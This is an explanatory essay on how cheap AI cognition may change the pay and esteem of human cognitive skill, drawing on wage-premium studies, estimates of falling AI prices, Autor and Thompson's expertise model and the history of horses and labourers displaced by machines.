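# What happens to the market and social value of cognitive skill when it becomes cheap

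## What cognitive skill has been worth, and how cheap machine cognition has become

Cognitive skill is the ability to do mental work such as reasoning, writing, calculating, planning or diagnosing. Through the twentieth century, people with more of it usually earned more, and they often enjoyed respect and influence as well. This was partly because the skill was useful and partly because it was scarce, since people acquire it slowly and cannot copy it to one another. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now do a growing share of the same work at a low and falling price. How this affects the value of human skill depends on whether one means its market value or its social value.

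The market value of a skill is the pay it earns. Its social value is the esteem, deference and influence it brings apart from pay. The two often go together, but not always. Most chess grandmasters are much admired but earn little from chess, while many well-paid specialists do work that outsiders have never heard of.

### Price and usefulness

Neither sort of value measures how useful a skill is. In the eighteenth century, Adam Smith pointed out that water costs almost nothing although nobody can live without it, while diamonds are expensive and meet few needs. Later economists explained this by how much buyers would pay for the last unit sold. A household with plenty of water would pay very little for one more litre, so every litre sells at that low price, even though the household would pay a fortune to avoid losing all its water. Diamonds are rare enough that someone will pay a high price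 for even the last one on sale.

Competent prose or a correct diagnosis could become as cheap as tap water and stay just as necessary. A fall in the price of cognitive skill would therefore not show that thinking had become less important. It would hurt people who sell the skill for a living and help people who buy it, and most working people do some of both.

Four terms from economics help explain who gains and who loses. A scarcity rent is the extra pay, above what a worker could earn elsewhere, that comes from having a skill few others have. A translator of a rare language who earns $90,000, and whose next-best job would pay $60,000, collects a rent of $30,000. A substitute is an input that can replace another, so a greater supply of it lowers the other's price. Tax software, for example, lowers the fee an accountant can charge for a simple return. A complement makes another input more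 useful, so a greater supply of it raises the other's price. Better scanners, for example, find more operable tumours, which raises demand for surgeons. The skill premium is the extra pay that goes with more schooling or higher measured ability, such as the gap between a graduate's wage and a school leaver's. Only part of that premium is scarcity rent, because some of it compensates for the years and fees spent on training.

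### What cognitive skill paid before AI

School certificates are a rough guide to what people can do, so the best evidence on the price of skill itself comes from surveys that test adults and ask what they earn. *Returns to skills around the world* (Hanushek, Schwerdt and colleagues, 2015) used data for 23 countries from PIAAC, an international survey of adult skills. It found that workers in their prime years earned, on average, 18 percent more for each extra standard deviation of numeracy, which is about the gap between a person in the middle of the range and one who outscores five people in six.

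Countries varied widely around that average. The figure was 28 percent in the United States and between 12 and 15 percent in eight countries, including all the Nordic ones. It was lower where more workers belonged to unions, where the law protected jobs more strictly and where the public sector was larger. These are correlations, and numerate people probably differ from others in ways that a numeracy test does not measure. Still, the reward associated with the same measured ability was roughly twice as high in some rich countries as in others, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that a skill has a natural price.

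Records of schooling go back much further than records of tested skill. Economists often describe them as a race between education and technology: new technology raises the demand for educated workers, schools and colleges raise the supply, and the skill premium rises or falls according to which grows faster. Katz (2025), in *Beyond the Race between Education and Technology*, models an economy with S skilled and U unskilled workers, who can partly replace one another. If employers pay each group what its last member adds to output, the model implies this relation between the wages of the two groups:

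ln(wₛ / wᵤ) = ln(α / (1 − α)) + ρ ln(a / b) − (1/σ) ln(S / U)

Here wₛ and wᵤ are the skilled and unskilled wage, α reflects the share of work activities that goes to skilled workers, and a and b are the productivity of each group. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily employers can swap one group for the other, and ρ equals 1 − 1/σ. Technology affects the relative wage through the first two terms, and education affects it through the last. For example, if σ were 2 and technology didn't change, a 10 percent rise in the number of skilled workers relative to unskilled ones would cut the relative wage of skilled workers by about 5 percent.

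In the United States, the demand for educated workers has outpaced the supply in some periods and lagged behind it in others. During the nineteenth century, factories and large firms needed more educated workers while few young people could attend high school, and clerks pulled ahead of production workers in pay. High schools spread quickly from about 1910, and the pay premiums for white-collar work and for a high school education fell sharply until 1960. The college premium narrowed between 1914 and 1950, recovered, dipped in the 1970s when a large number of graduates entered the workforce, and rose from 1980 as computers increased the demand for graduates.

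By 1980 the growth of schooling had also slowed. Americans born in 1951 completed 13.2 years of school on average, 5.9 more than those born in 1876, but Americans born 42 years later completed only about 1.1 years more. Katz attributes three quarters of the rise in US wage inequality between 1980 and 2000 to rising returns to education.

The model has done worse since. Katz finds the college premium flat from 2015, where the model predicts a further rise, and *The College Wage Premium in the Generative AI Era* (2026) records a sharp fall after 2022. A critique from the Institute for New Economic Thinking (2025) dates the model's trouble earlier, because the premium has barely risen since 2000. Weaker demand is a likelier cause of the plateau than a sudden glut of graduates. The Minneapolis Fed, a regional branch of the US central bank, notes that growing supply pushed graduate wages down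 in the 1980s, when the premium rose, much as it did in the 2010s, when the premium stood still. Demand began to weaken years before any AI system could write a usable essay, which makes it hard to blame AI for the whole of the recent decline.

### The falling price of machine cognition

Schools take most of two decades to produce a skilled worker. The supply of machine cognition grows much faster, and its price has fallen accordingly. In *The plunging price of thought*, a report for the research group Epoch AI, Roodman (2026) tracked the cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks, or standard tests, covering mathematics, science and games of skill. Since 2023 that cost has fallen by about 47 percent a quarter, or about thirteenfold a year. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) estimate that this decline is six times as fast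 as that for computing and 18 times as fast as that for lithium batteries.

One example of the falling price of machine cognition comes from GPQA Diamond, a doctoral-level multiple-choice exam in physics, chemistry and biology. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75 percent on it for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna scored about as well for $0.0004 a question. *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* (Tabarrok 2026) puts the decline at 725-fold.

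Other methods show prices falling more slowly. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) also tracks the price of reaching a fixed benchmark score, and finds that it fell by a factor of five to ten a year. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) studies a marketplace where software developers can switch easily between AI models. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) uses the posted prices of models across the whole range on sale to measure how the price of a token, the fragment of text by which sellers bill, changed at constant capability.

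| Estimate | What the authors priced | Period | Fall per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roodman | Cheapest way to reach a fixed score on five benchmarks | Since 2023 | About 92% (13-fold) |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Running a benchmark at a fixed score, best-value models | April 2024 to November 2025 | 80–90% (5- to 10-fold) |
| Zhang and colleagues | Quality-adjusted price on one marketplace | 2024 to 2026 | About 70% |
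| Zhu | Posted price per token at fixed capability, all benchmarked models | January 2025 to July 2026 | About 40% (range 10–59%) |

Much of the gap between the estimates comes from which models each one tracks. An employer considering whether a machine could take over a task will look for the cheapest model that is good enough, and the two higher estimates come closest to tracking such models. An average over all models on sale better describes the market as a whole.

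The high figures should be discounted somewhat, because exam results may not carry over to jobs and Zhu found signs that some models had seen benchmark questions during training. Newer models also tend to use more tokens to finish a task, so a lower price per token may not make the work cheaper. Zhu could not establish any quality-adjusted fall in the price of a completed task, although the available token counts covered too few of the cheapest models to test Roodman's estimate. A given ability is expensive when a machine first acquires it and soon becomes cheap, but the most capable models have become more expensive to run, by a factor of three to eighteen a year according to Gundlach and colleagues.

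Even the companies that make the models struggle to keep the extra profit that scarcity brings. Zhang and colleagues found that, after its launch period, a leading model lost half its share of marketplace revenue within twelve weeks, mostly to newer models from rival firms.

A project at GitHub, a Microsoft company that hosts programmers' code, illustrates what these prices mean in a workplace. *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* (Stephen Toub, 2026) describes how the company rewrote the software that runs its AI coding assistant. AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with limited supervision, wrote most of the new version, more than 800,000 lines in the programming language Rust, in about fourteen and a half weeks. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) reports that Toub put the cost at around $120,000 for the AI plus roughly three weeks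 of his own time, and estimated that before agents the job would have taken a team a year or two. If that team had been five engineers who each cost $200,000 a year, it would have cost between $1 million and $2 million, and the AI bill would have been 6 to 12 percent of that.

GitHub sells the tool that did the work, and in its publicity it credited the port to one engineer and a team of agents. Jovanović (2026), in *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration*, says this is true only in a narrow sense, because Toub's teammates connected the new software to other programs and reviewed the changes. The port consisted of 128 separate batches of changes, with automated tests and human review (InfoQ, *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite*, 2026), but no person read all of the new code.

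The task also suited the agents unusually well. Engineer's Codex points out that the old program served as a specification for the new one, so the agents could check their work against it, whereas a new product has no such template. The saving also did not come directly out of anyone's wages. Toub thinks a rewrite of this size was not affordable before agents, which suggests that GitHub would have left the old program alone without them. The agents substituted for engineers whom GitHub would probably never have assigned to the job, and they complemented the engineer who knew what to ask for.

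### Wiener's comparison

The comparison between machines that replace muscle and machines that replace thought is almost as old as the electronic computer. In the introduction to *Cybernetics*, dated November 1947, Norbert Wiener described the first industrial revolution as "the devaluation of the human arm by the competition of machinery". He wrote that no American labourer could live on a wage low enough to compete with a steam shovel, and that the new revolution was bound to devalue the brain in the same way, "at least in its simpler and more routine decisions".

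Wiener also qualified his forecast. Skilled carpenters, mechanics and dressmakers had to some degree survived the first industrial revolution, he wrote, and skilled scientists and administrators might survive the second. But once the second revolution was complete, a person of average ability or less would have "nothing to sell that it is worth anyone's money to buy".

Wiener's boundary between routine and skilled work has not held up well, because a machine now answers doctoral-level science questions for a small fraction of a cent. The GitHub case suggests a different boundary, between work whose result someone can check and work in which the hard part is deciding what the result should be. But it is only one case, and this boundary may also move.

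Wiener's argument is mainly about pay, and it assumes that the labourer has nothing to offer except digging. Whether cheap machine cognition lowers wages in general depends on how often it substitutes for people and how often it complements them, and on whether people whose old skill has lost its market value can find another one to sell.

Wiener thought the answer was a society built on human values other than buying and selling. This assumes that people can keep their standing when there is no longer a market for their work. But much of the esteem for clever people depends on their being unusual, and many societies have treated ability as a reason some people deserve more than others. It is an open question whether that esteem can last once ability is no longer scarce, and we cannot answer it from wage data.

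Wiener also worried about power. He took his warning to American union leaders and concluded that the labour movement was experienced in disputes over wages and conditions but unprepared for larger political questions. Some of his colleagues hoped that a better understanding of people and society would outweigh the new science's contribution to the concentration of power, but Wiener called this "a very slight hope". Workers have been able to press employers because employers needed their work, and governments that depend on taxes from that work have had a reason to listen to workers. Cheap machine cognition could weaken both kinds of pressure, even if incomes held up.

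## How a skill loses its price when a machine supplies it

Once a machine can do a task, its cost sets a ceiling on what anyone will pay a person to do it. Suppose a machine costs $40 an hour to run and does ten times as much of the task per hour as a worker. It then produces the worker's hourly output for $4, and no employer who needs only that task will pay the worker more, however many years the worker spent in training. In general, firms switch to the machine when r / m < w, where r is the machine's hourly cost, m is its output as a multiple of a worker's, and w is the hourly wage. The machine's cost has to include checking its work, and checking can be most of the cost when errors are hard to spot.

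Few people sell a single task, though. When a machine takes over one part of a job, the worker has more time for the other parts and gets more done in a day. The product becomes cheaper to make, and competition pushes sellers to pass some of the saving on to customers, who may buy more. Whether the worker's pay rises or falls depends on how much more customers buy and on how many other people can do the rest of the job.

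### Two kinds of clerk

In *Expertise*, Autor and Thompson (2025) built a model around that second condition. They start with two American occupations that computers transformed after 1980. Accounting clerks recorded transactions and reconciled bank statements, while inventory clerks compiled stock records and computed prices. Software could do much of both jobs, but pay and employment in the two occupations moved in opposite directions.

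| Occupation | Employed, 1980 | Employed, 2018 | Hourly pay, 1980 | Hourly pay, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bookkeepers, accounting and auditing clerks | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | $13.07 | $18.17 |
| Stock and inventory clerks | 0.54 million | 1.48 million | $14.30 | $12.43 |

After inflation, accounting clerks' pay rose by 39 percent while almost a third of their jobs disappeared, and inventory clerks' pay fell by 13 percent while their numbers nearly tripled. Autor and Thompson attribute the difference to the tasks that computers did not take over. Accounting clerks still had to solve problems and make decisions that take training, while inventory clerks mostly had to count, weigh and shelve things.

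In this model, expertise is the trained ability to do a task that most people cannot. An occupation is a bundle of tasks, and a worker must be able to do every task that a machine does not. People differ in expertise along a single scale, so anyone who can do a harder task can also do the easier ones, and the hardest task left to workers determines who can enter the occupation. Every occupation includes some generic tasks, such as greeting customers or boxing light items, which almost anyone can do but no machine can.

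If a machine takes over the hardest task in an occupation, people who could not do that task before can enter, and their competition lowers the pay of those already there. If a machine takes over an easy task, experts can spend more of their time on the hard part and usually earn more. The same task can be hard for one occupation and easy for another. In *Beyond Job Displacement*, Autor and Thompson give the example of proofreading, which is a chore for a professor and the core skill of an editorial assistant. A good proofreading program could therefore help the professor and hurt the editorial assistant.

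In the formal version of the model, automation moves from less expert tasks to more expert ones. A worker's pay rises with each step because machines do more of the supporting work. Once a machine can do the worker's hardest task, pay drops at once to what an untrained person earns. Rising pay is therefore weak evidence that a skill is safe. Real automation does not always follow the model's order. Factories ruined skilled handloom weavers while still employing people for simple work.

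### A worked example

Suppose each insurance claim takes an hour of judging, which 1,000 people can do, and an hour of filling in forms, which 5,000 people can do, including those 1,000. The 1,000 work as assessors and do both tasks, handling 500 claims an hour. They earn $30 an hour, so a claim costs $60. Any of the 5,000 could earn $20 an hour elsewhere. Now suppose a machine takes over one of the two tasks at negligible cost.

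The result depends on the price elasticity of demand, which is roughly the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1 percent. The table shows the resulting employment and hourly pay at three elasticities.

| Price elasticity of demand | Machine fills in the forms (1,000 people qualify) | Machine judges the claims (5,000 people qualify) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,000 employed at $42 | 4,500 employed at $20 |
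| 1 | 1,000 employed at $30 | 1,500 employed at $20 |
| 0.5 | 866 employed at $20 | 866 employed at $20 |

In the first row, a machine that fills in the forms lets the 1,000 assessors handle 1,000 claims an hour, twice as many as before. The price has to fall to about $42 for customers to want that many, but each claim now takes only an hour of work, so an assessor earns about $42 an hour. If the machine judges the claims instead, 5,000 people can do the remaining work, and competition among them pushes pay down to $20 an hour. A claim then costs $20, customers buy nine times as many as they did without a machine, and 4,500 people have work. The original assessors lose their scarcity rent of $10 an hour.

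At an elasticity of 0.5, it no longer matters which task the machine takes. Sales grow too little to keep 1,000 people busy, so even the experts compete for work until they earn only what they could get elsewhere. In this example, a machine that learns to judge claims cuts the price by two-thirds, and the occupation grows only if that more than doubles sales, which requires an elasticity above about 0.63.

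A licence could protect the assessors' rent. If the law allowed only the original 1,000 to handle claims, at an elasticity of 2 they would earn $42 even after a machine took over the judging, because nobody else could compete for the forms. Something similar could happen in medicine. Autor and Thompson suggest that AI diagnosis could let nurse practitioners do more of what doctors now do, and they expect medical guilds to resist.

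In the example, automating the forms excludes nobody, since 1,000 people qualify before and after. Nobody is excluded in Autor and Thompson's formal model either, where employment in such an occupation falls only relative to occupations that have opened up to more workers. Automating easy tasks can exclude people only if skill at those tasks had helped them get hired. Hosseini and Lichtinger (2026), in *Generative AI and Occupational Entry Barriers*, include this possibility by letting strength in one task make up for weakness in another. Suppose 200 of the assessors judged claims poorly but qualified because they were good at the forms. Once the forms are automated, they no longer qualify, and at an elasticity of 2 the remaining 800 earn about $47 instead of $42.

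For small changes, Hosseini and Lichtinger derive an approximate rule, which in simplified notation is:

Δ ln(pay) ≈ [(d − 1)g − n] / (d + s)

Here g is the gain in productivity, n is the number of newly qualified people who would take the job as a share of the existing workforce, d is the price elasticity of demand, and s is how strongly the supply of workers responds to pay. If d is 2, newcomers equal to 10 percent of the workforce cancel out the effect of a 10 percent productivity gain on pay. If d is 1, the productivity gain doesn't change pay, and any newcomers reduce it.

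### How demand changes over time

Autor and Thompson assume that d is above 1 in every occupation, so their prediction that experts gain when machines take the easy tasks depends on customers buying much more of a product when it gets cheaper. That response can weaken as an industry matures. Bessen (2017), in *Automation and Jobs*, studied two centuries of the US textile, steel and car industries and found that automation first added jobs, because demand was highly elastic, and later cut them, once customers had most of what they wanted. VoxEU's *Automation and jobs* gives the example of clothing. In the early nineteenth century the average adult owned one set of clothes, so people bought much more cloth when its price fell. By the middle of the twentieth century most people had full closets, and further price cuts increased sales much less.

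Nobody knows how much demand for cognitive work will grow as it gets cheaper. GitHub's rewrite, which the company would probably not have commissioned at the old price, suggests plenty of unmet demand for software. Demand for tax returns is probably less elastic, because a household needs only one a year.

Saturated demand may also explain some of what happened to accounting clerks. Autor and Thompson acknowledge that the number of clerks could have fallen because firms needed only so much bookkeeping, rather than because fewer people qualified. Limited demand alone would tend to lower pay. But if firms kept their best clerks and let the others go, average pay could have risen even if no individual clerk got a raise.

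### Measuring expertise by its vocabulary

Two occupations cannot establish a general pattern, so Autor and Thompson tested the model on 303 occupations that cover civilian employment in the United States. They measured expertise independently of pay, using the words in official job descriptions. Specialists use rare words for things they discuss often and other people rarely discuss, so a task scores as expert if its description contains words that are uncommon in general reading and concentrated in a few subjects. "Luminance", for example, appears about once in ten million words, nearly a thousand times less often than "color". An occupation's score is the average of its tasks' scores.

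The measure is crude. One task for physicists, devising procedures for the physical testing of materials, scores below average because its description uses only ordinary words. Dental assistants score higher than computer scientists. The scores still track pay fairly well. An occupation with an expertise score one standard deviation higher paid about 18 percent more in 1980 and 36 percent more in 2018. After controlling for education and broad type of occupation, the gaps were about 7 and 13 percent.

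Autor and Thompson compared the government's 1977 catalogue of occupations with its 2018 successor to find out which tasks had been removed or added. Because the two rarely use the same words for the same task, the researchers used a language model to convert each description into 1,536 numbers representing its meaning. They treated two descriptions as the same task if their numbers were close enough, and set the cut-off after checking 600 proposed matches by hand. They counted a 1977 task with no match in 2018 as removed and a 2018 task with no match in 1977 as added.

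Pay and employment moved in opposite directions when an occupation's expertise score changed, as the model predicts. When the score rose by a tenth of a standard deviation, the occupation's pay rose by about 1.8 percent and its employment fell by about 5 percent, relative to other occupations. By contrast, occupations that gained tasks tended to gain both pay and jobs. A study that counts only how many of a job's tasks a machine can do would miss the opposite movement of pay and employment.

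Results vary widely around these averages. In lecture slides that share the paper's title, Autor and Thompson (2026) report that changes in expertise account for only about 4 percent of the otherwise unexplained variation in pay growth and about 2 percent of that in employment growth. They also could not precisely separate changes in what a given worker earned from changes in who did the job, so inventory clerks' average pay could have fallen partly because the newcomers would have earned less anywhere.

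A further test comes closer to showing cause and effect. About two thirds of the tasks that disappeared between 1977 and 2018 were routine, the kind that computers could take over. Autor and Thompson calculated how each occupation's expertise would have changed if it had lost all its routine tasks, and found that these changes predicted both rises and falls in pay. The prediction for employment held only after they dropped four occupations whose numbers had collapsed, including telephone operators. These occupations are an important exception to the model because machines left people very little to do.

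Taxi drivers are a popular illustration of the model. In MIT Sloan's *A new look at how automation changes the value of labor*, Thompson said that satellite navigation had automated drivers' knowledge of local streets, which led to lower wages and many more drivers. The slides, however, show that taxi drivers and chauffeurs earned 16 percent more in real terms in 2018 than in 1980, compared with 20 percent more in other occupations. The number of drivers more than tripled between those years, mostly after 2000. Ride-hailing apps arrived in the same period and probably account for much of that growth.

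### Early tests on AI

The first large test on AI supports the model's predictions about pay but not about jobs. Bouke Klein Teeselink and Daniel Carey compared hundreds of millions of job postings in 39 countries from before and after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. According to King's College London's *Study identifies key elements which determine impact of AI on jobs* (2026), pay rose where AI could do the less skilled parts of a job and fell where it could do the specialised parts. In other accounts of the study, *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) calls the rise slight, and *AI Exposure Scores* (2026) says pay stagnated where AI could do the specialised parts.

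*AI Exposure Scores* also reports that automation of expert tasks predicted job losses, whereas the model predicts that such occupations will grow. One possible reason is that new workers take time to enter these occupations. Hosseini and Lichtinger simulate how workers move between occupations as AI makes retraining easier, and find that it takes nine years for about 80 percent of the effect on pay to appear. Another possible reason is that demand in these occupations is less elastic than the model assumes. Two or three years of job postings are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

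Hosseini and Lichtinger also used a language model to rate how AI would change more than 19,000 tasks, including tasks people would still do but with less training. In their projection, pay rises sharply in the most expert occupations, because few people are close to qualifying for them even with AI's help. In the occupations just below them, newcomers cancel much of the gain. Overall, pay becomes more unequal between occupations, although easier entry alone would make it more equal.

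People in the same job can also fare differently. Freund and Mann (2025) project that office workers who are best at processing information will leave and take pay cuts, while colleagues who are better at coordinating people or dealing with customers will stay and earn more.

### When few tasks are left

All of these predictions depend on some work remaining for people. Autor and Thompson assume that machines cannot do the generic tasks in their model, and their proofs hold only while automation stays below a set limit. As fewer tasks remain, the model's results become more extreme until they break down.

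In the insurance example, if machines did everything except six minutes of judging on each claim, the 1,000 assessors could handle 10,000 claims an hour, 20 times as many as at the start. If the elasticity of demand were still 2, a claim would cost about $13 and an assessor would earn $134 an hour. If it were 0.5, there would be work for only about 274 people, at $20 an hour. The first outcome requires a market that keeps growing, and the markets in Bessen's industries eventually stopped growing. In either case, the occupation disappears once machines can also do the judging.

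In the model, people who lose expert work move to generic work, where pay rises as automation advances because cheaper expert services make the rest of the economy more productive. The model therefore predicts that if AI took over cognitive tasks and left physical and personal ones to people, many professionals would suffer large losses and people who never had their skills would gain somewhat.

New tasks could also replace the old ones. In *Beyond Job Displacement*, Autor and Thompson note that about 60 percent of Americans employed in 2018 worked in specialties that did not exist in 1940, although the people who benefit from new expertise are usually not those who lost the old kind. But more than three quarters of the tasks that US occupations added between 1977 and 2018 were abstract, such as analysis and design, which AI systems increasingly do. New work raises the price of human skill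 only if people can learn it before machines can, or do it more cheaply once machines have learned it.

Autor and Thompson say they developed their framework for marginal automation, in which machines take some tasks and leave others. If machines could do every task, including the generic ones, it would no longer matter which workers qualified for which tasks. Workers could not escape the limit on pay for one task by moving to another, so the cost of a machine would limit their whole wage.

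## Muscle power: why horses lost their place and labourers did not

Working horses are the closest historical case of workers whom machines replaced at almost every task. Engines also took over much of people's heavy work, yet unskilled labourers came to earn far more than before. Comparing the two helps show what might protect people who sell cognitive skill, and how far they can rely on that protection.

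### The rise and fall of the working horse

Railways replaced horses on long journeys but complemented them on short ones, and for most of the nineteenth century the second effect was larger. In early 1830, 29 coaches a day ran between Liverpool and Manchester. By 1833, with a railway open, only one did, according to *Learning more from horse employment history*, an essay on the forum LessWrong. But trains also brought more passengers and goods to every station, and horses had to carry them from there to people's doors. The number of horses working in English transport quadrupled between 1851 and 1901. Horses also became more expensive. *Horse drawn society* (2008) records that one railway company paid £54 17s in 1872 for the type of horse it had bought for £44 10s five years earlier.

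The number of horses in the United States grew sixfold between 1840 and 1900 (Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee, excerpted in Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*). In England, the number peaked in 1901, long after the industrial revolution (Clark 2006, *A Farewell to Alms*). The internal combustion engine reversed this growth. *Reshaping the Landscape* (Olmstead and Rhode 2001) traces the later decline on American farms.

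| Animals counted | Date | Number | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working horses, Britain | Early 1800s | About 1 million | Clark |
| Working horses, England | 1901 | 3.25 million | Clark |
| Working horses, England | 1924 | Under 2 million | Clark |
| Horses and mules, United States | 1900 | Over 21 million | Equitable Growth |
| Horses and mules, US farms | 1918 | 26.7 million | Olmstead and Rhode |
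| Horses and mules, US farms | 1960 | Under 3 million | Olmstead and Rhode |

The English peak may include some horses that did little work. Austen (2024), in *Changes through the ages*, also gives a total of more than three million horses for late Victorian Britain, but says only that at least one million were working animals.

Tractors took decades to replace farm horses because the early ones could do only part of the job. They could plough, but they were too big and clumsy to weed between rows of growing crops. In 1915, a tractor maker assured farmers in a sales booklet that some horses would always be necessary for light jobs, which was reasonable given the tractors then on sale but proved wrong as tractors improved. A tractor that could weed between rows went on sale in 1924, and rubber tyres later made tractors useful for hauling. In 1940, about four-fifths of American farms with a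 tractor still kept horses or mules.

### Why no wage could save the horse

An unemployed person can often find work by accepting lower pay. Clark points out that there was also some wage at which every horse could have stayed in work, but it was too low to pay for the horse's feed. An owner gains from keeping a working horse only if its daily work is worth more than its daily keep. If a tractor can do the same work for 50 cents, the horse's work is worth at most 50 cents, and an owner who spends 60 cents on its keep loses money every day. This is true even if the horse is relatively better at ploughing than at hauling.

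Feed got cheaper as tractors spread, partly because fewer animals were eating it. The price of hay fell by half between 1910 and 1930. In the comments on the LessWrong essay, its author suggests that the other costs of keeping a horse, such as shelter, veterinary care and the farmer's time, were probably decisive. The US Department of Agriculture estimated that by 1944 tractors were saving farmers 760 million hours a year in looking after draft animals. The author concedes that these other costs weaken the comparison with people, because AI could lower the price of many more human necessities than tractors did for horses.

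Breeders responded to the tractor well before most farmers had given up their horses. Olmstead and Rhode divide the price of a grown horse by the cost of rearing one, a ratio they call "Dobbin's q". When it falls below one, buying a horse is cheaper than raising one. They estimate that a lasting 10 percent fall in the ratio reduced the number of colts per horse by about 7 to 9 percent. By the early 1930s breeders were producing only half the colts needed to maintain the population, and the average age of draft animals rose from about 9 years in 1923 to more than 12 by 1935.

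The nearest human equivalent is training. Experienced members of a profession can stay busy for years after it has stopped being worthwhile for young people to join. Employment figures for the whole profession would then show the decline late, much as the number of working horses did in the 1920s.

### Leontief's forecast

The economist Wassily Leontief predicted that human labour would become less important in production, as horses had on farms after the tractor arrived. In a 1982 passage quoted in Conversable Economist's *Automation and Job Loss* (2016), he wrote that machines had so far displaced muscle but were now taking over the functions of the nervous system, "performing first simple and then increasingly complex mental tasks". His chapter from the following year, which Fabius Maximus (2015) reproduces, bases the prediction on the argument that a machine could in principle replace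 any worker who follows specific instructions.

US unemployment passed 10 percent in 1982, so the forecast seemed timely. Unemployment then fell and has mostly stayed well below that level. Most economists came to regard the comparison as a mistake. The history of unskilled labourers gives them good reason to, although those labourers waited a long time for higher pay.

### The slow rise in labourers' pay

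Allen (2009), in *Engels' pause*, estimates that output per British worker rose by 46 percent between 1780 and 1840, while real wages (wages adjusted for prices) rose by only 12 percent. The worst period for pay was the first three decades of the nineteenth century. From 1840 to 1900, output per worker rose by 90 percent and real wages by 123 percent.

| Period | Output per worker, growth per year | Real wage, growth per year |
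|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.26% | 0.39% |
| 1800–1830 | 0.63% | 0.00% |
| 1830–1860 | 1.12% | 0.86% |
| 1860–1900 | 1.03% | 1.61% |

Historians disagree about how far wages fell behind. Crafts (2020), in *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*, puts the growth of output per worker between 1780 and 1840 at about 39 percent, and cites two wage series that rose much faster than Allen's. Clark's rose by 46.5 percent, and Humphries and Weisdorf's, from *Unreal Wages*, rose by 35 percent. *Unreal Wages* uses the pay of men on annual contracts because nobody knows how many days a year day labourers worked.

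Crafts keeps Allen's wage data but rejects the idea that employers took most of the gains. The prices of British manufactures fell faster than the cost of living, so wages could grow slowly relative to the prices of what workers bought but faster relative to the prices of what they produced. Measured in the second way, the labour share of national income rose slightly, from 56 percent in 1800 to 60 percent in 1860, whereas in Allen's figures it fell to 44 percent.

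On either account, living standards improved very little for decades. Acemoglu and Johnson (2024) describe conditions in Manchester in the 1830s as appalling and think that prosperity became widely shared only after about 1850. They also quote other economic historians, who judged that wages took longer than an average working lifetime to catch up with productivity, so the eventual rise came too late to help someone who started work in 1800.

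These series cover manual workers in general. For the unskilled, Clark compares the earnings per person of a labouring couple with the average income of all English adults. Those earnings were 47 percent of the average in the 1770s, 46 percent in the 1850s and 57 percent in 2004. The relative income of unskilled workers roughly held steady while machines spread through the economy, and rose later.

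### Why labourers' pay rose in the end

Physical strength did lose much of its importance. In the 1860s, male farm workers in parts of Britain ate about 4,500 calories a day to fuel ten hours of physical labour. Modern American men, who are generally bigger, eat about 2,700. Machines took over threshing, which had used as much as a quarter of all farm labour, and later reaping and mowing. Labourers had rioted over threshing machines in 1830.

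But labourers supplied more than strength. Clark argues that they could also recognise and handle objects, which machines did badly, and deal with other people. Somebody had to steer the new machines, feed them and clear up after them. In shops and restaurants, a pleasant manner brought in customers. Almost everyone has these abilities, so workers earned little extra for having them. The abilities could still become more valuable, because each worker who used them now had powerful equipment.

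Clark also credits a falling birth rate, which kept the supply of workers down. This probably helped in the twentieth century, but it cannot explain the first rise in pay, because English fertility began to fall only in the 1890s. Allen's explanation fits the dates better. New technology increased the demand for capital, and profits rose until savings from them had paid for enough mills, machines and railways. Wages then grew with productivity. Crafts puts more weight on slow productivity growth and on a population growing so fast that in earlier centuries it would have cut real wages by about a quarter.

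Capital can raise wages in this way only if people are needed to operate it. More looms required more people to watch them, but tractors created no new work for horses. Labourers eventually benefited from investment because they could still do work that machines could not. Much of the delay may be due to the time it took to build up the capital.

### What strength was worth to men and women

The declining importance of strength also changed the relative position of women. In *The Gender Gap, Fertility, and Growth*, Galor and Weil (1996) assume that men and women are equally able to do mental work but that men have more physical strength. Machinery makes mental work more productive and does less for strength. In simplified notation, if m is the wage for mental work and b is what a man's extra strength earns, then:

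women's pay / men's pay = m / (m + b)

Suppose b is £6 a week. If m is £4, a woman earns £4 and a man £10, so she earns 40 percent as much as he does. If machinery raises m to £24, she earns £24 and he earns £30, so she earns 80 percent as much. The man's strength still brings in £6, but that is a much smaller share of his pay. Galor and Weil add that higher pay for women raises the cost of having children. Families then have fewer children, capital per worker rises and the pay gap narrows further.

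English wages have moved in the direction the model predicts. Clark reports that women working as field labourers between 1770 and 1860 earned 43 percent as much as men, and that unskilled women in Britain now earn about 80 percent as much per hour. Schooling, law and custom also changed over that time, so the comparison cannot show how much of the change came from machinery.

In cotton weaving, men and women did the same task with the same machines. In Lancashire in 1886, women weavers produced 82 percent as much as men. Yet the average woman in the cotton industry earned 68 percent as much as the average man, because only men held skilled jobs such as foreman or mechanic. Machinery had reduced the advantage of strength, but men kept other advantages that had little to do with it.

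Women's legal position improved in the same period. English women gained entry to universities by 1869, stronger property rights in marriage by 1882 and a vote in national elections in 1918. The falling value of muscle may have contributed to these gains, but the dates alone cannot establish that machinery caused them. Clark suggests that women's growing influence within families contributed to the fall in births.

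Strength has kept some of its social value in sport. A forklift truck can lift more than any weightlifter, but people watch weightlifting to see what a person can do. Horses have also kept a role in sport and leisure, though a much smaller one than they had before. The United States had 5.3 million horses in 1999, almost all for recreation, and Austen says that British owners now keep them purely for leisure and sport. Sport can preserve admiration for an ability, but it provides a living for only a small fraction of the people who once sold that ability.

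### Does the comparison carry over to cognition?

Labourers could move into work that required abilities engines lacked. If machines take over reasoning, writing and diagnosis, people whose jobs consist of those tasks will also need abilities that machines lack. The obvious candidates are dexterity and social skill, which kept labourers employed, although in Autor and Thompson's model many professionals who move into such work lose much of their pay.

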